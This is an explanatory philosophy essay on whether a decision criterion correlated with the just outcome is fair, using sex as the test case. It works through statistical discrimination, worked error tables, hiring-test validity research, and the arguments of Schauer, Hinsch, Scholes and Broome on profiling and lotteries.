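# Can a criterion be fair because it is correlated with the just outcome? The test case of sex

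## The dispute and the terms it needs

Courts, employers, insurers and parole boards often cannot observe the fact they care about when they make decisions about people. A jury did not see the crime, and an employer cannot see how well an applicant will do the job. They rely instead on substitutes such as testimony, exam marks, criminal records and age. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have argued since at least the 1970s about when such a substitute is a fair basis for treating one person worse than another, and sex is one of their standard test cases.

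The argument usually begins when a critic objects that someone has lost a job or gone to prison because of a feature that is not itself ability or guilt. *SFFA and the Wrong of Race-Based Statistical Discrimination* (2026), a Note in the Harvard Law Review, quotes the philosopher Lawrence Blum to identify the basic wrong as using an "irrelevant characteristic to select someone for disadvantage or benefit". In its example, an employer who has nothing against women is choosing between a man and a woman. She wants a return on what she spends training new staff and has read that women on average take more leave than men, so she hires the man. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means treating people differently because a group they belong to differs statistically in something the decision-maker cares about. They contrast it with taste-based discrimination, where the employer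 dislikes women and would reject the applicant whatever the figures were.

The defender answers that the feature is correlated with the just outcome. Nobody can directly observe an applicant's future or a defendant's past, and a criterion that tends to pick out the right people is better than guessing. This is the correlation defence. It requires only a positive correlation between a feature C and a fact T, which means that T is more likely given C than without it, or P(T | C) > P(T | not C). The link need not be causal. The Note observes that ice cream sales could be used to predict drownings because the two rise together, although ice cream does not cause drownings.

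The critic replies with the sex rejoinder, which starts from the fact that sex is correlated with such outcomes too. Sex predicts leave-taking, as in the employer's case. It also predicts crime, and a PBS article gives the example of employers who pass over men because men as a group commit more of it. Sex predicts earnings as well. The legal scholar Sonja Starr reports in *Statistical Discrimination* (2023) that American courts routinely use earnings tables broken down by race and sex to calculate damages for a death, so the family of a Black girl receives far less than the family of an otherwise identical white boy. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, using sex as a stand-in for things like creditworthiness or future crime is illegal in most contexts and widely thought morally problematic.

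If the rejoinder is right about sex, a fair criterion needs more than correlation with the just outcome. But juries and examiners rely on imperfect indicators every day, and hardly anyone wants them to stop. The question is what a fair criterion has that sex lacks. It may have nothing that sex lacks, in which case sex is sometimes a fair criterion or a great many accepted criteria are unfair.

### Target, criterion and error

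American commercial airlines may not employ pilots over sixty-five because, as *SFFA and the Wrong of Race-Based Statistical Discrimination* explains, age is a fairly reliable sign of poorer vision and hearing and slower reflexes. The rule is a convenient example for defining terms.

The target is what the decision is meant to track, here unfitness to fly. The criterion is the feature on which the decision rests, here being over sixty-five. The criterion is a proxy because it stands in for something else with which it is correlated, and we should always say what that is, here unfitness. Writers on algorithms often use the word differently, as when they call a postcode a proxy for race. There the proxy stands in for a protected trait, meaning a trait such as race or sex that law or morality restricts as a basis for decisions. The base rate is the share of a group that has the target. Anyone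 who defends the age limit assumes that the base rate of unfitness is higher among pilots over sixty-five than among younger ones.

The rule will make two kinds of error. It grounds some pilots who see and react perfectly well (false positives), and it lets some unfit pilots fly because they are only fifty (false negatives). The false positive rate is the share of fit pilots whom the rule grounds, and the false negative rate is the share of unfit pilots whom it lets fly. Both rates group pilots by their actual fitness, whereas predictive value groups them by how the rule classifies them and is the share of grounded pilots who are unfit. These measures are easy to confuse. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in explaining the false positive rate, divides by everyone predicted to have the trait, which gives one minus the predictive value rather than the false positive rate as statisticians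 define it.

"Positive" here means that the decider judges the person to have the target, whether or not that is good for the person. When the target is unfitness or guilt, a person wrongly judged positive has a grievance. When the target is ability, a false positive is a weak candidate who benefits from the error, and the person with a grievance is the false negative, an able applicant whom the employer turned away.

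A feature can be correlated with what the decider wants without being correlated with what is just. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* describes a restaurant owner who would lose racist customers by hiring staff of a certain race. Race is then relevant to the owner's profits, but refusing to hire on that ground still looks like discrimination. The correlation defence properly applies only when the feature is correlated with something that ought to settle the decision, such as guilt in a criminal court or skill in an audition. The sex rejoinder is most interesting in those cases, because the critic cannot answer the defence simply by arguing that the decider is aiming at the wrong thing.

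### What makes an outcome deserved, and what only points to it

Claims about desert have the standard form "A deserves X by virtue of P", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Philosophers call P the desert basis. When X is punishment, P is having committed the offence. In Aristotle's example, flutes are scarce and should go to the best players, so P is playing well.

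A witness who saw the stabbing is not a P of this sort, because her testimony only indicates guilt, while the stabbing constitutes it. If she had been looking the other way, the attacker would deserve exactly the same punishment, though the court might never find out. If there had been no stabbing and she testified to one by mistake, the accused would deserve no punishment.

A test score, like the witness, is an indicator. A law school wants students with an aptitude for legal reasoning but cannot observe that aptitude before they arrive, so it uses their marks on an admissions test. The mark is distinct from the aptitude, and however good the test is, some applicants will have one without the other. Even a pilot's eye examination is an indicator, since it uses vision in a clinic today as a sign of vision in a cockpit next month. But a score may not be an indicator in every decision. If a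 school offers a prize for the highest mark, the mark itself constitutes the claim to the prize.

The critic's opening complaint, "That is not guilt itself," is true of a defendant's sex, but it is equally true of eyewitness testimony, fingerprints and confessions. A court that refused every criterion short of guilt itself could not convict anyone. So the defender is right to ask the critic for more than the observation that a criterion is a stand-in. The critic tries to provide more with the sex rejoinder.

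### Procedures that can miss

The American political philosopher John Rawls worked out a classification of procedures that shows where the correlation defence applies. It turns on whether there is a standard for the right result that does not depend on the procedure, and on whether the procedure is certain to meet it. (Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, calls that standard a "criterion", which is not the sense the word has here.)

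Perfect procedural justice has both a standard for the just outcome and a procedure guaranteed to produce it. For example, suppose several people want to share a cake and the fair division is an equal one. One person cuts the cake and takes the last piece. Since the others will choose the larger slices first, the cutter does best by making all the slices equal.

In imperfect procedural justice, there is a standard for the right result but no procedure that is sure to reach it. Rawls's example is the criminal trial, in which the defendant should be found guilty if and only if they committed the offence. A court may follow the law to the letter and still convict an innocent person. Rawls attributes the injustice in such a case to "a fortuitous combination of circumstances" rather than to human fault.

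Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for a just outcome. If people make a series of fair bets, freely and without cheating, whatever distribution of money they end up with is fair because of how it came about. The bets must actually take place, since a distribution is not justified merely because fair bets could have produced it.

The correlation defence belongs to imperfect procedural justice. A coin toss to decide which team bats first has no correct result to be correlated with, and the cake-cutter's method does not need the defence because it guarantees the correct result. A trial needs it because even the fairest one available will sometimes reach the wrong verdict. A critic therefore cannot show that a criterion is unfair just by pointing to someone for whom it gave the wrong result.

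The open question is whether an imperfect procedure is fair simply to the extent that it tends to get things right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think accuracy accounts for a large part of a procedure's fairness. The same entry adds that a procedure can treat people unjustly along the way, for instance by giving them no proper chance to put their case or by forcing humiliating disclosures from them. Rawls leaves room for this too, since he wants rules of evidence that serve the truth "consistent with the other ends of the law". Psychologists have found that in many cases people care more about fair treatment by an institution than about how they fare in the end. Because this finding is about what people value, it cannot settle what fairness is, but it suggests that objecting to an accurate rule is not eccentric.

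### Worse than others, or worse than one is due

In 1974, Feinberg drew another distinction that helps clarify the critic's complaint. Sometimes what a person is due depends only on facts about that person. If someone has promised John the whole pie, John is due the whole pie. In other cases, such as when no one has promised John anything, his fair share depends on how many others have a claim. A non-comparative complaint is that I got less than I was due, while a comparative complaint is that I got less than others with the same claim.

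A grievance about punishment can be comparative or noncomparative. In *More on the Comparative Nature of Desert*, Avraham and Statman (2013) imagine Adam and Eve, who have the same record. Adam receives the punishment they both deserve, and Eve receives a lighter one. Adam's punishment is no more than he deserves, so if he has a grievance, it can only be comparative, and philosophers disagree about whether he has one. An innocent prisoner, by contrast, has a grievance that doesn't depend on how other defendants were treated.

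A comparison can be hypothetical. Suppose a manager with an all-female staff fires one employee for being a woman. No man was treated better, but she was treated worse than she would have been as a man, and that is enough for the dismissal to look discriminatory.

Objections to using sex as a criterion need not be purely comparative, a matter of women faring worse than men or the reverse. An able applicant whom an employer rejects for her sex can complain that a man no better than she is got the job, and also that she was due an assessment of her abilities and never had one. Evidence that answers one complaint may not answer the other. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) makes a related criticism of the statistical measures that computer scientists use to test for fairness, nearly all of which compare groups. A defendant whom a court jails on legally irrelevant grounds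 has a complaint even if the court treats every group equally badly, and a comparison of groups will miss it.

### Three kinds of decision, four criteria

A correlation may justify more in some kinds of decision than in others, and the examples in the literature come from at least three settings.

A verdict concerns a past act, and whether the defendant did it was settled before the trial began. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) opens with a man on trial for sexual battery. The victim has testified, but no physical evidence supports the testimony. The prosecution wants to show instead that he committed similar acts before, grew up in a violent home and suffered abuse himself, because people who fit that profile are more likely than others to commit the crime. The correlation defence is least popular in cases like this. Di Bello and O'Neil point out in *Profile Evidence,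 Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions* that many people oppose such evidence even where the correlations are reliable and the jurors are unprejudiced.

Selection by merit concerns an ability that the candidate already has or lacks, even if that ability may be hidden. Places are usually scarce, as flutes are in Aristotle's example, so a candidate's claim to one depends on how good the other candidates are.

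Prediction concerns conduct that has not happened yet. A judge setting bail wants to know whether the defendant will offend again, and an insurer wants to know who will crash. There is no present fact for the prediction to match, which changes what accuracy means. If a score means that seven in ten of the people who receive it will reoffend, and seven in ten do, the score was accurate, even for the three who did not. Desert also applies less readily to prediction. A young driver who pays a higher premium is not being punished for a crash, and it takes some argument to identify the just outcome that youth is supposedly correlated with.

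Real decisions mix these. A sentencing judge may look back at the crime and forward to the risk of another. The employer who worried about leave was making a prediction in what the applicants probably thought was a contest of merit.

Four criteria will serve as test cases for any proposed line between fair and unfair: sex, age, a prior conviction, and a score on a job test. Sex is included because the rejoinder depends on it. Like sex, age is neither an achievement nor a fault, yet few people object when the law sets minimum ages for driving, drinking and marriage, and a maximum age for airline pilots. A prior conviction normally records something the person did. It predicts further offending, and judges weigh it when setting bail, but using it to prove a new charge is less accepted. The job test is closest to what most people regard as a fair criterion, but it too is a proxy for ability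 and will turn away some good candidates.

If a distinction between fair and unfair criteria excludes sex only by also excluding the job test, employers would have almost no basis for their decisions. If it allows the test for reasons that would equally allow sex, the rejoinder remains unanswered. Age and prior convictions are harder cases because accepted practice permits their use in some decisions but not others, and a good account should explain why.

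## What an imperfect criterion delivers, and the case for using it

How useful a correlation is to a decision-maker depends on how strong it is and on what the decision-maker would do without it. Suppose a court has 1,000 accused people before it and can observe only whether each has a certain feature, F. Of the 800 people with F, 480 (60%) are guilty, as are 60 (30%) of the 200 without it.

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
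|---|---|---|---|
| With F | 480 | 320 | 800 |
| Without F | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

Suppose the court convicts everyone with F and acquits everyone else. It convicts 480 guilty people and acquits 140 innocent people, for a total of 620 correct verdicts. It also convicts 320 innocent people and acquits 60 guilty people. If the court can observe only F, no other rule would give it more correct verdicts, because most accused people with F are guilty and most without it are innocent.

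Still, 620 correct verdicts is less impressive than it sounds, because a court that convicted all 1,000 people would be right 540 times. A closer comparison is with a court that also convicts 800 people but chooses them by lot. On average, it would convict 80% of the 540 guilty people (432) and acquit 20% of the 460 innocent people (92), giving 524 correct verdicts, 96 fewer than a court using F.

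Statisticians often measure the correlation between two yes-or-no features with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when the features are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. To calculate it, multiply the two numbers in the table where F and guilt agree, subtract the product of the two where they disagree, and divide by the square root of the four totals multiplied together:

φ = (480 × 140 − 320 × 60) / √(800 × 200 × 540 × 460)
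= (67,200 − 19,200) / 199,359
= 48,000 / 199,359 ≈ 0.24

Phi could not reach 1 here, since 800 people have F and only 540 are guilty. Even if every guilty person had F, phi would be only 0.54. Dividing the numerator of phi by the 1,000 accused gives 48, which is both the number of extra guilty people the court catches by using F rather than a lottery (480 against 432) and the number of extra innocent people it spares (140 against 92). Together they make up the 96 extra correct verdicts.

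### Who bears the errors

The court convicts 320 innocent people if it uses F, and would convict 368 on average if it drew lots. The innocent as a group therefore do better under the F rule. But that rule convicts all 320 innocent people who have F and none of the 140 who lack it, while in the lottery every innocent person runs the same 80% risk of conviction.

If the court switched from the rule to the lottery, it would on average spare 64 innocent people with F and convict 112 innocent people without F. An innocent person with F would prefer the lottery, even though it convicts more innocent people overall. The false positive rate under the rule is 70% (320 of 460), but no individual faces a 70% risk, because the rule convicts every innocent person with F and none without it.

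In *Differences That Make a Difference*, the philosopher Wilfried Hinsch argues that both kinds of error can give someone a complaint, but not the same one. A convicted person who is innocent suffers for a reason that is false of them. A convicted person who is guilty suffers no such injustice, but may still object that the procedure is arbitrary if most of the other guilty people escape because they happen not to fit the profile. The second complaint would be weak in the example, where the court catches 89% of the guilty.

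Hinsch proposes scoring a profile by the share of true cases it detects minus its false positive rate. (He calls the false positive rate "specificity", which in statistics means one minus that rate.) The F rule scores 0.89 − 0.70 = 0.19, and a lottery scores 0 however many people it convicts. Hinsch then weights the first term, because the two errors are rarely equally bad. He thinks it may be better to leave guilty people unpunished than to punish innocent ones, but that in child protection it is better to protect some children who don't need it than to miss children who urgently do.

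Such weights can reverse the conclusion about F, because the figure of 620 counts every mistake equally. Of every ten people with F, six are guilty and four are innocent, so convicting them makes sense only if a wrongful conviction is less than one and a half times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The English jurist William Blackstone put the ratio at ten to one. A court that agreed with him and knew only F would acquit everybody. Beating a lottery is therefore a fairly low standard for F in a criminal court, which is free to convict no one. It is a more serious test where someone has to be chosen, as when an employer has five jobs to fill.

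### What a correlation adds to other evidence

Phi summarises a whole table. For a single case, the likelihood ratio is more useful. It compares how common a piece of evidence is among people with the target with how common it is among those without the target. In the example, 480 of the 540 guilty people have F (88.9%), and so do 320 of the 460 innocent people (69.6%). The likelihood ratio of F is 88.9 / 69.6, or about 1.28.

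The ratio measures how far the evidence should move an opinion. Before the court looks at F, the odds that an accused person is guilty are 540 to 460, or about 1.17 to 1. If the person has F, multiplying by 1.28 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, the 60% in the table. Lacking F is stronger evidence, because only 11.1% of guilty people lack it, compared with 30.4% of innocent people. Multiplying by that ratio, about 0.37, lowers the odds to 0.43 to 1, or 30%.

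A high ratio does not by itself make a conclusion likely. The Prindle Institute's *Stereotyping and Statistical Generalization* gives the example of Steve, whose personality sketch sounds like a librarian's. Farmers outnumber librarians by more than forty to one, so even if a librarian is twenty times as likely as a farmer to fit the sketch, Steve is more than twice as likely to be a farmer.

A criterion can also be correlated with the target but add nothing once the decision-maker has better evidence. Suppose the court in the example obtains phone records showing who was at the scene. Of the people with F, 500 were there, of whom 450 are guilty, and 300 were not, of whom 30 are guilty. Of the people without F, 50 were there, of whom 45 are guilty, and 150 were not, of whom 15 are guilty. These figures add up to the original table, so F is as strongly correlated with guilt as before. But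 the guilty share is 90% among people who were at the scene and 10% among the rest, with or without F. In symbols, P(guilty | phone record and F) = P(guilty | phone record). Statisticians say that the phone record screens off F.

A court that convicted on the phone records alone would be right 900 times and would convict 55 innocent people instead of 320. A court that had the records and also counted F would do worse than one that ignored it. If it multiplied the odds from the phone records by the likelihood ratio of F, it would put the probability of guilt for someone at the scene at 92% with F and 77% without, when the right figure is 90% for both.

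Better evidence does not always screen off weaker evidence, and whether it does depends on the particular evidence. If people with F were more often guilty even among those whom the records placed at the scene, F would still be informative. So the claim that a decision-maker's knowledge of the person makes a group statistic irrelevant is empirical, and it may be false.

### How well interviews and tests pick good workers

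Psychologists have measured correlations of this sort in hiring for decades. They call the correlation between applicants' scores on a selection method and their later job performance the method's validity. For years the standard figures came from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, in which tests of general mental ability and structured interviews both had a validity of .51. A structured interview puts the same job-related questions to every applicant and scores the answers on a fixed scale. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that the true correlations were considerably lower.

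Their argument concerns a statistical correction. An employer can observe the performance only of people it has hired. If it hired them for their high test scores, the low scorers are missing from the data, and the correlation between scores and performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust it upwards. As the same team explains in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), earlier reviews took the size of the adjustment from studies that tested applicants and followed them into the job. But about 80% of studies test existing employees, nearly all of whom were hired on some other basis, and most of those studies need little adjustment.

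The last column of the table below converts the revised figures into the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen applicants would be the better worker, assuming scores and performance both follow a bell curve. Choosing between them at random would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 revision | Picks the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | 64% |
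| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | 63% |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | 61% |
| General mental ability test | .51 | .31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | 52% |

These are averages. For structured interviews, Sackett and colleagues put the middle 80% of validities between .18 and .66, so one employer's interviews may be several times as informative as another's. Performance is also hard to measure, and many of the studies do not say what their measure of "overall performance" includes.

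Later work on ability tests has mostly lowered the estimate further. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century (40,740 people) and estimated the correlation at .22. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, found a steep fall over four waves of data. At the extremes, test scores accounted for 42.3% of the variation in performance in the older figures and 2.6% in the recent ones (correlations of about .65 and .16). They attribute the drop largely to rising education, because employers now use degrees as a stand-in for ability and the people who reach the test are already similar. If that is right, the test became less useful because employers had already screened applicants by degree, and a correlation found in one pool of applicants may not hold in another.

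Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the revised ranking "flawed and misleading". They argue that it compares corrected figures for some methods with uncorrected figures for others, and that it lists a trait such as ability alongside a technique such as the interview, which can measure many different traits. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that most of these objections are unrelated to the principle of conservative estimation that Bobko and colleagues set out to attack. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, also support the tests' continued use. The dispute matters to an employer choosing a method, but it matters less here because, even at the old figure of .51, a test would pick the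 better of two applicants only about 67% of the time.

With a phi of 0.24, the F rule tracks guilt about as well as an ability test now tracks job performance, and somewhat better than an unstructured interview does. The comparison is loose, because phi applies to yes-or-no features and has a lower maximum in the example. Still, anyone who rejects F only because the correlation is too weak would also have to reject many ordinary hiring methods.

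The hiring research also includes examples of criteria that add little to better evidence. Sackett and colleagues combined six methods and obtained a validity of .61, which fell only to .56 when they left out the ability test. Situational judgement tests, which describe a problem at work and ask the applicant how to handle it, have a validity of about .26 on their own. In the combined formula they receive a small negative weight, so of two applicants with equal scores on the other five measures, the formula ranks the one who did worse on the situational test higher. Berry, Lievens and colleagues conclude in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix* that leaving out ability tests usually reduces accuracy little or not at all, while substantially reducing the gap in hiring rates between Black and white applicants. An employer's case for an ability test therefore depends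 on how much the test adds to everything else the employer knows or could cheaply find out, not on its correlation with performance alone.

### The case for generalising

The fullest defence of deciding by imperfect indicators is *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), a book by the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer. Schauer first sets aside generalisations with no statistical basis. Some of the rest hold without exception, for example that all bachelors are unmarried or that no human is nine feet tall. Others are just true more often of one group than of the rest, for example that bulldogs have bad hips or that teenagers drive badly. Schauer mainly defends this last kind. Nobody has time to investigate every case in depth, so such generalisations are, in his words, "an unavoidable feature of our decision-making existence".

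That is a practical argument, and a critic might answer that people should do without generalisations whenever they can. Hinsch has a deeper argument that they never can. Everything we know about a particular person consists of general features, such as being punctual or having lied before, and beliefs about how people with those features tend to behave. Even to call a judge fair is to predict future cases from past ones. A person's record is informative only because people with similar records tend to act in similar ways. So someone who says "Don't judge me by my group", apparently asking to be judged on their own record, can't reject all inference of this kind without rejecting the record too.

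If this is right, the critic cannot object to F simply because the court is generalising. This does not show that every accurate generalisation is fair, and Hinsch does not think so. He holds that a practice is wrongful when the burdens it puts on some people are unreasonable given its benefits, counting the interests of those who lose by it at least equally. Schauer's argument likewise answers one objection to using F but not others. There is a separate dispute, important for criminal verdicts, about whether some evidence is about the particular person in a way that statistics are not.

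The other half of the defence concerns the people harmed when a decision-maker refuses to use a predictor. They are easy to overlook because the argument usually starts from someone the predictor has harmed. If the court in the example replaced F with the lottery, it would convict 48 more innocent people on average. If airlines dropped the age limit for pilots and put nothing in its place, the harm would fall on passengers. In Hinsch's child-protection case, it would fall on children too young to complain.

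Dogs provide a more extreme case that doesn't raise questions of human rights. Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* introduces Schauer's book with figures on pit bulls, which made up 1% of American dogs but accounted for 20 of 28 recorded deaths from dog bites. Pit bulls were thus about seventy times as common among the dogs that killed as among dogs in general. Despite this very high likelihood ratio, a ban on the breed would be wrong about nearly every dog it covered, because 20 deaths in a country with tens of millions of dogs means that almost no pit bull ever kills anyone. Whether to ban the breed depends on how bad a death is compared with the loss of a harmless pet, which the correlation does not settle.

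Schauer takes his model from insurance, where most people accept premiums based on the accident rates of groups. He also points out that treating people fairly can mean ignoring real differences between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with airport security, where every passenger's bag goes through the scanner although some passengers pose much more risk than others. The example is a good answer to the view that fairness always requires finer distinctions. It gives less support to the F rule, because the scanner burdens everyone alike while the F rule burdens only people with F.

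The dispute between those who decide by rules and those who want each case judged individually goes back to Plato and Aristotle, according to *Can Stereotyping and Profiling Ever Be Good Things* (Herrington, 2004), a review of Schauer's book. Aristotle contributed the virtue of equity, which corrects a sound general rule in a case where it goes wrong. Hinsch infers from this that a decision-maker with nothing better may fairly act on an accurate profile, but acts unfairly if they know, or could easily discover, that the profile is wrong about the person in front of them. A court that could get the phone records by asking for them would therefore lose its excuse for using F. Hinsch admits that there is no clear way to decide how much effort counts as "easily."

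### Hiring by group statistics

The defence is harder to sustain in hiring, because employers can usually find out more than they do. Scholes (2014), in *You Are Not Worth the Risk*, imagines an employer who has narrowed fifty applicants down to twelve good ones and can interview only five. Two of the twelve smoke. The employer has read research suggesting that smokers are less productive on average, and in many places employers can legally reject applicants for smoking. May she drop those two to save herself some trouble?

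Several philosophers had treated lawful statistical hiring as morally innocent because it involves no contempt for anyone. Scholes thinks it warrants real concern but stops short of calling it wrong, and allows that a full study of the employer's position and her alternative methods might justify it. Such hiring could be profitable even without an average difference between groups. A cautious employer may avoid a group whose members are as good on average but vary more. She may also avoid people she finds hard to assess, for example by rejecting every graduate of a foreign college she has never heard of.

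Scholes's main objection is that smoking has only a statistical link to ability and so reveals nothing about what this applicant has done or can do, whereas an engineering degree is direct evidence of it. Hinsch's argument weakens this contrast somewhat, because an employer who reads anything into a degree is also relying on how people with degrees tend to perform. The hiring figures weaken it further. Years of job experience are as directly work-related as anything on an application form, yet they predict performance worse than almost any other method on the list. Steel and Fariborzi call using degrees to assess ability "incredibly inefficient". Evidently, a criterion can be about work without being informative. If Scholes is right to prefer the degree, the reason must be something other than accuracy.

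Scholes offers other reasons. People who buy insurance know that the company will treat them as an average, and they accept this in return for protection. Job applicants have made no such bargain and may not know that the employer is treating them this way. Work is also a large part of how people think of themselves, so it is more degrading to be treated as a bundle of risks by an employer than by an insurer. The practice also intrudes on private life. An applicant who smokes must quit, lie about it, or lose the job by admitting it or refusing to answer.

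She adds an example of a self-fulfilling prediction. British managers of a company in West Africa were encouraged to promote African staff. They did so, but they expected the staff to do badly and took responsibilities away from their new posts, which left the staff no chance to show that they could do the work. An employer who justifies distrusting members of a group by citing the group's low performance may be citing a result of that distrust.

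None of these reasons depends on the statistic being inaccurate, so they still apply when it adds information beyond an applicant's record. Scholes remarks that the group figure seems to have no further relevance once the employer knows an applicant has won repeated promotions. That would be correct if the promotions screened off smoking, as the phone records screened off F. But if smokers with equally good records still did slightly worse on average, the figure would be relevant to productivity, and the case for ignoring it would have to rest on degradation, liberty or consent.

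### When a lottery would be fairer

So far the lottery has served only as a benchmark that any useful criterion should beat. In *Fairness* (1990), the philosopher John Broome explains why a lottery can be fairer than a method with better results. He divides the reasons for giving someone a good into claims, which are duties owed to that person, and other reasons, such as the benefit to everybody else. In his account, fairness concerns only claims and requires satisfying them in proportion to their strength.

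This creates a problem when two people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided. One of them gets nothing, despite having as strong a claim as the other. If they draw lots, each gets an equal chance, which Broome regards as a kind of substitute satisfaction. His best-known example is a mission so dangerous that whoever goes will probably die. One candidate has talents that make her more likely to succeed, though no more likely to survive. Sending her would give the best result, but her talents do not weaken her claim to stay at home, so fairness favours drawing lots. Broome does not say that fairness must take priority, and if enough depends on the mission, it may be right to send her anyway.

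The innocent people in the court example have equal claims too. F affects what the court has reason to believe about them, but not what they are owed. Under the rule, 140 of them have their claims to acquittal fully met and 320 have theirs ignored. Under the lottery, each has a one-in-five chance of acquittal. On Broome's account, the lottery is fairer among the innocent even though it is right less often, and this explains why an innocent person with F could object to the rule while admitting that it is more accurate.

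It is much harder to believe that the court should actually draw lots. The lottery gives the same one-in-five chance of acquittal to 540 guilty people, who have no claim to it, and equalizing the chances means convicting 48 more innocent people. An innocent person is owed an acquittal, and an equal chance of one is a poor substitute. In Feinberg's terms, the lottery addresses a comparative complaint by giving more people a noncomparative one. The better response to the innocent people with F is to look for the phone records.

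Broome's argument has more force when places are scarce and the criterion is weak. An employer who uses an unstructured interview to choose between two applicants picks the better one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. She makes six more correct choices in a hundred, but people who interview badly are turned away every time they apply. She could keep most of the benefit of her better methods by using them to rule out the clearly weak applicants and then drawing lots among the applicants these methods cannot distinguish. Whether fairness requires this depends on what claims applicants have. If the most able applicant has the strongest claim to the job, as Aristotle thought the best flute player had to the best flute, then a lottery gives weaker claims the same chance as stronger ones, though it may still be the right response to a near tie. If nobody has a claim to the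 job and the employer simply wants good workers, Broome's principle does not apply.

The case for drawing lots is stronger when many employers would otherwise use the same criterion. Suppose an able applicant with F applies to ten employers. If each draws lots and gives every applicant a one-in-five chance, the probability that all ten reject this applicant is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If all ten reject people with F, the applicant is certain to be rejected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman about lenders who share one scoring system. They argue that an arbitrary criterion, though not a moral problem in itself, can become one when everybody uses it and the same people lose access to a whole class of opportunities.

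A defender of F could reply that F was also assigned by lottery, if people have it through no choice of their own and anyone might have been born with it. But nobody held that lottery to distribute jobs or acquittals, and nobody repeats it. A person with F must accept the result of a single draw, made before they were born, in every later decision based on F.

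## Sex as a counterexample

None of the calculations about F depended on what F was. A defender who rests the case for F on those calculations alone has therefore defended every feature that would produce the same numbers, and sex could be one of them. In steps, the sex rejoinder goes like this:

1. If correlation with the just outcome is enough to make a criterion fair, then every criterion with that correlation is fair.
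2. In some decisions, sex is correlated with the just outcome.
3. In at least some of those decisions, deciding by sex would be unfair.
4. So correlation with the just outcome is not enough to make a criterion fair.

Anyone who accepts the three premises has to accept the conclusion. Premise 1 only defines "enough" and premise 2 is a matter of fact, so most objections are to premise 3, which is a moral judgement. The critic also has to imagine sex playing the same role that the defender wants for F, whether that is settling the decision by itself or being one consideration among several.

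The example of sex shows only that correlation with the just outcome is not enough to make a criterion fair. Similarly, being over eighteen is not enough to entitle someone to vote in a French presidential election, because the voter must also be French. It does not follow that age is irrelevant to voting, or that a particular forty-year-old may not vote. Correlation may still be necessary for fairness, since a court would have no reason to convict on a feature that had nothing to do with guilt. Another correlated criterion, F, may also have whatever else a fair criterion needs. A critic who argues "sex is correlated with guilt too, so F is unfair" has left out the premise that F shares whatever makes sex an unfair criterion.

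The rejoinder also doesn't apply to a defender who never thought correlation was enough. Someone might defend the use of prior convictions because they predict crime *and* because the offender chose to commit the earlier crimes. The critic then has to argue about that second condition instead.

### One table, three criteria

In the court with 1,000 accused people, 480 of the 800 with F are guilty, and so are 60 of the 200 without it. Suppose F is being male. The court convicts all 800 men and acquits all 200 women. Because of their sex, 320 innocent men go to prison and 60 guilty women go free.

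Now suppose F is having a prior conviction, and the court convicts everyone with a record. Or suppose F is failing a chemical test for traces of explosive on the hands. The test is reliable in the narrow sense that repeating it gives the same result, but 320 innocent people fail it because it also reacts to some household products.

All three courts convict the same number of innocent people, and all three are bad because four in ten of the people they convict are innocent. But the complaints against them differ. Someone who failed the chemical test can complain that it is not accurate enough, and that complaint would be much weaker if most of the errors were removed. A man convicted for being male would hardly be satisfied if a larger share of the other men on trial were guilty. The complaint of someone convicted because of a prior conviction falls somewhere between these two. People accept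 the use of prior convictions more readily in bail hearings than at trial.

A criminal court is a poor setting for comparing the three, because its standard of proof is high enough to rule them all out. Hiring has a lower standard. Suppose the 1,000 people are applicants for 800 jobs, and the target is doing the job well. Of the 800 applicants with F, 480 would do well, as would 60 of the 200 without it. If F is passing a job test, an employer who hires the 800 who passed is doing what employers ordinarily do, with a test about as informative as the ability tests they really use. If F is being male, an employer who hires the 800 men turns away 200 women, 60 of them able, which strikes most people as unfair. The first employer also turns away 60 able people, and all the other counts are the same too, so the counts cannot explain the difference in fairness.

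There are two objections to this. First, people may not really hold the numbers fixed. They know that tests are usually better than sex at picking good workers, so their unease about the second employer may partly be a suspicion that the figures are wrong. Second, the table covers only one decision by one employer. If many employers reject women and few use this particular test, the same women are rejected repeatedly, which is a numerical difference that the table doesn't show.

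### How well sex predicts violence

Premise 2 is well supported. According to the fact-checking site Lenz, victims of violence in the United States perceived the offender as male in about 3.2 million of 4.4 million incidents (73%) in 2021. If women committed all the rest, men committed about 2.7 times as many. Most people who die by violence are also men. The Office for National Statistics counted 522 homicide victims in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, of whom 366 were male.

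The United States has roughly 140 million men and boys aged twelve or over. Even if a different one had been responsible for each of the 3.2 million incidents, only about 2% of them would be offenders, so the American figure of 73% is not the share of men who are violent. Sex is a fairly good guide to who committed a crime when the only alternative is to guess, but it is useless for telling whether a given man has committed one.

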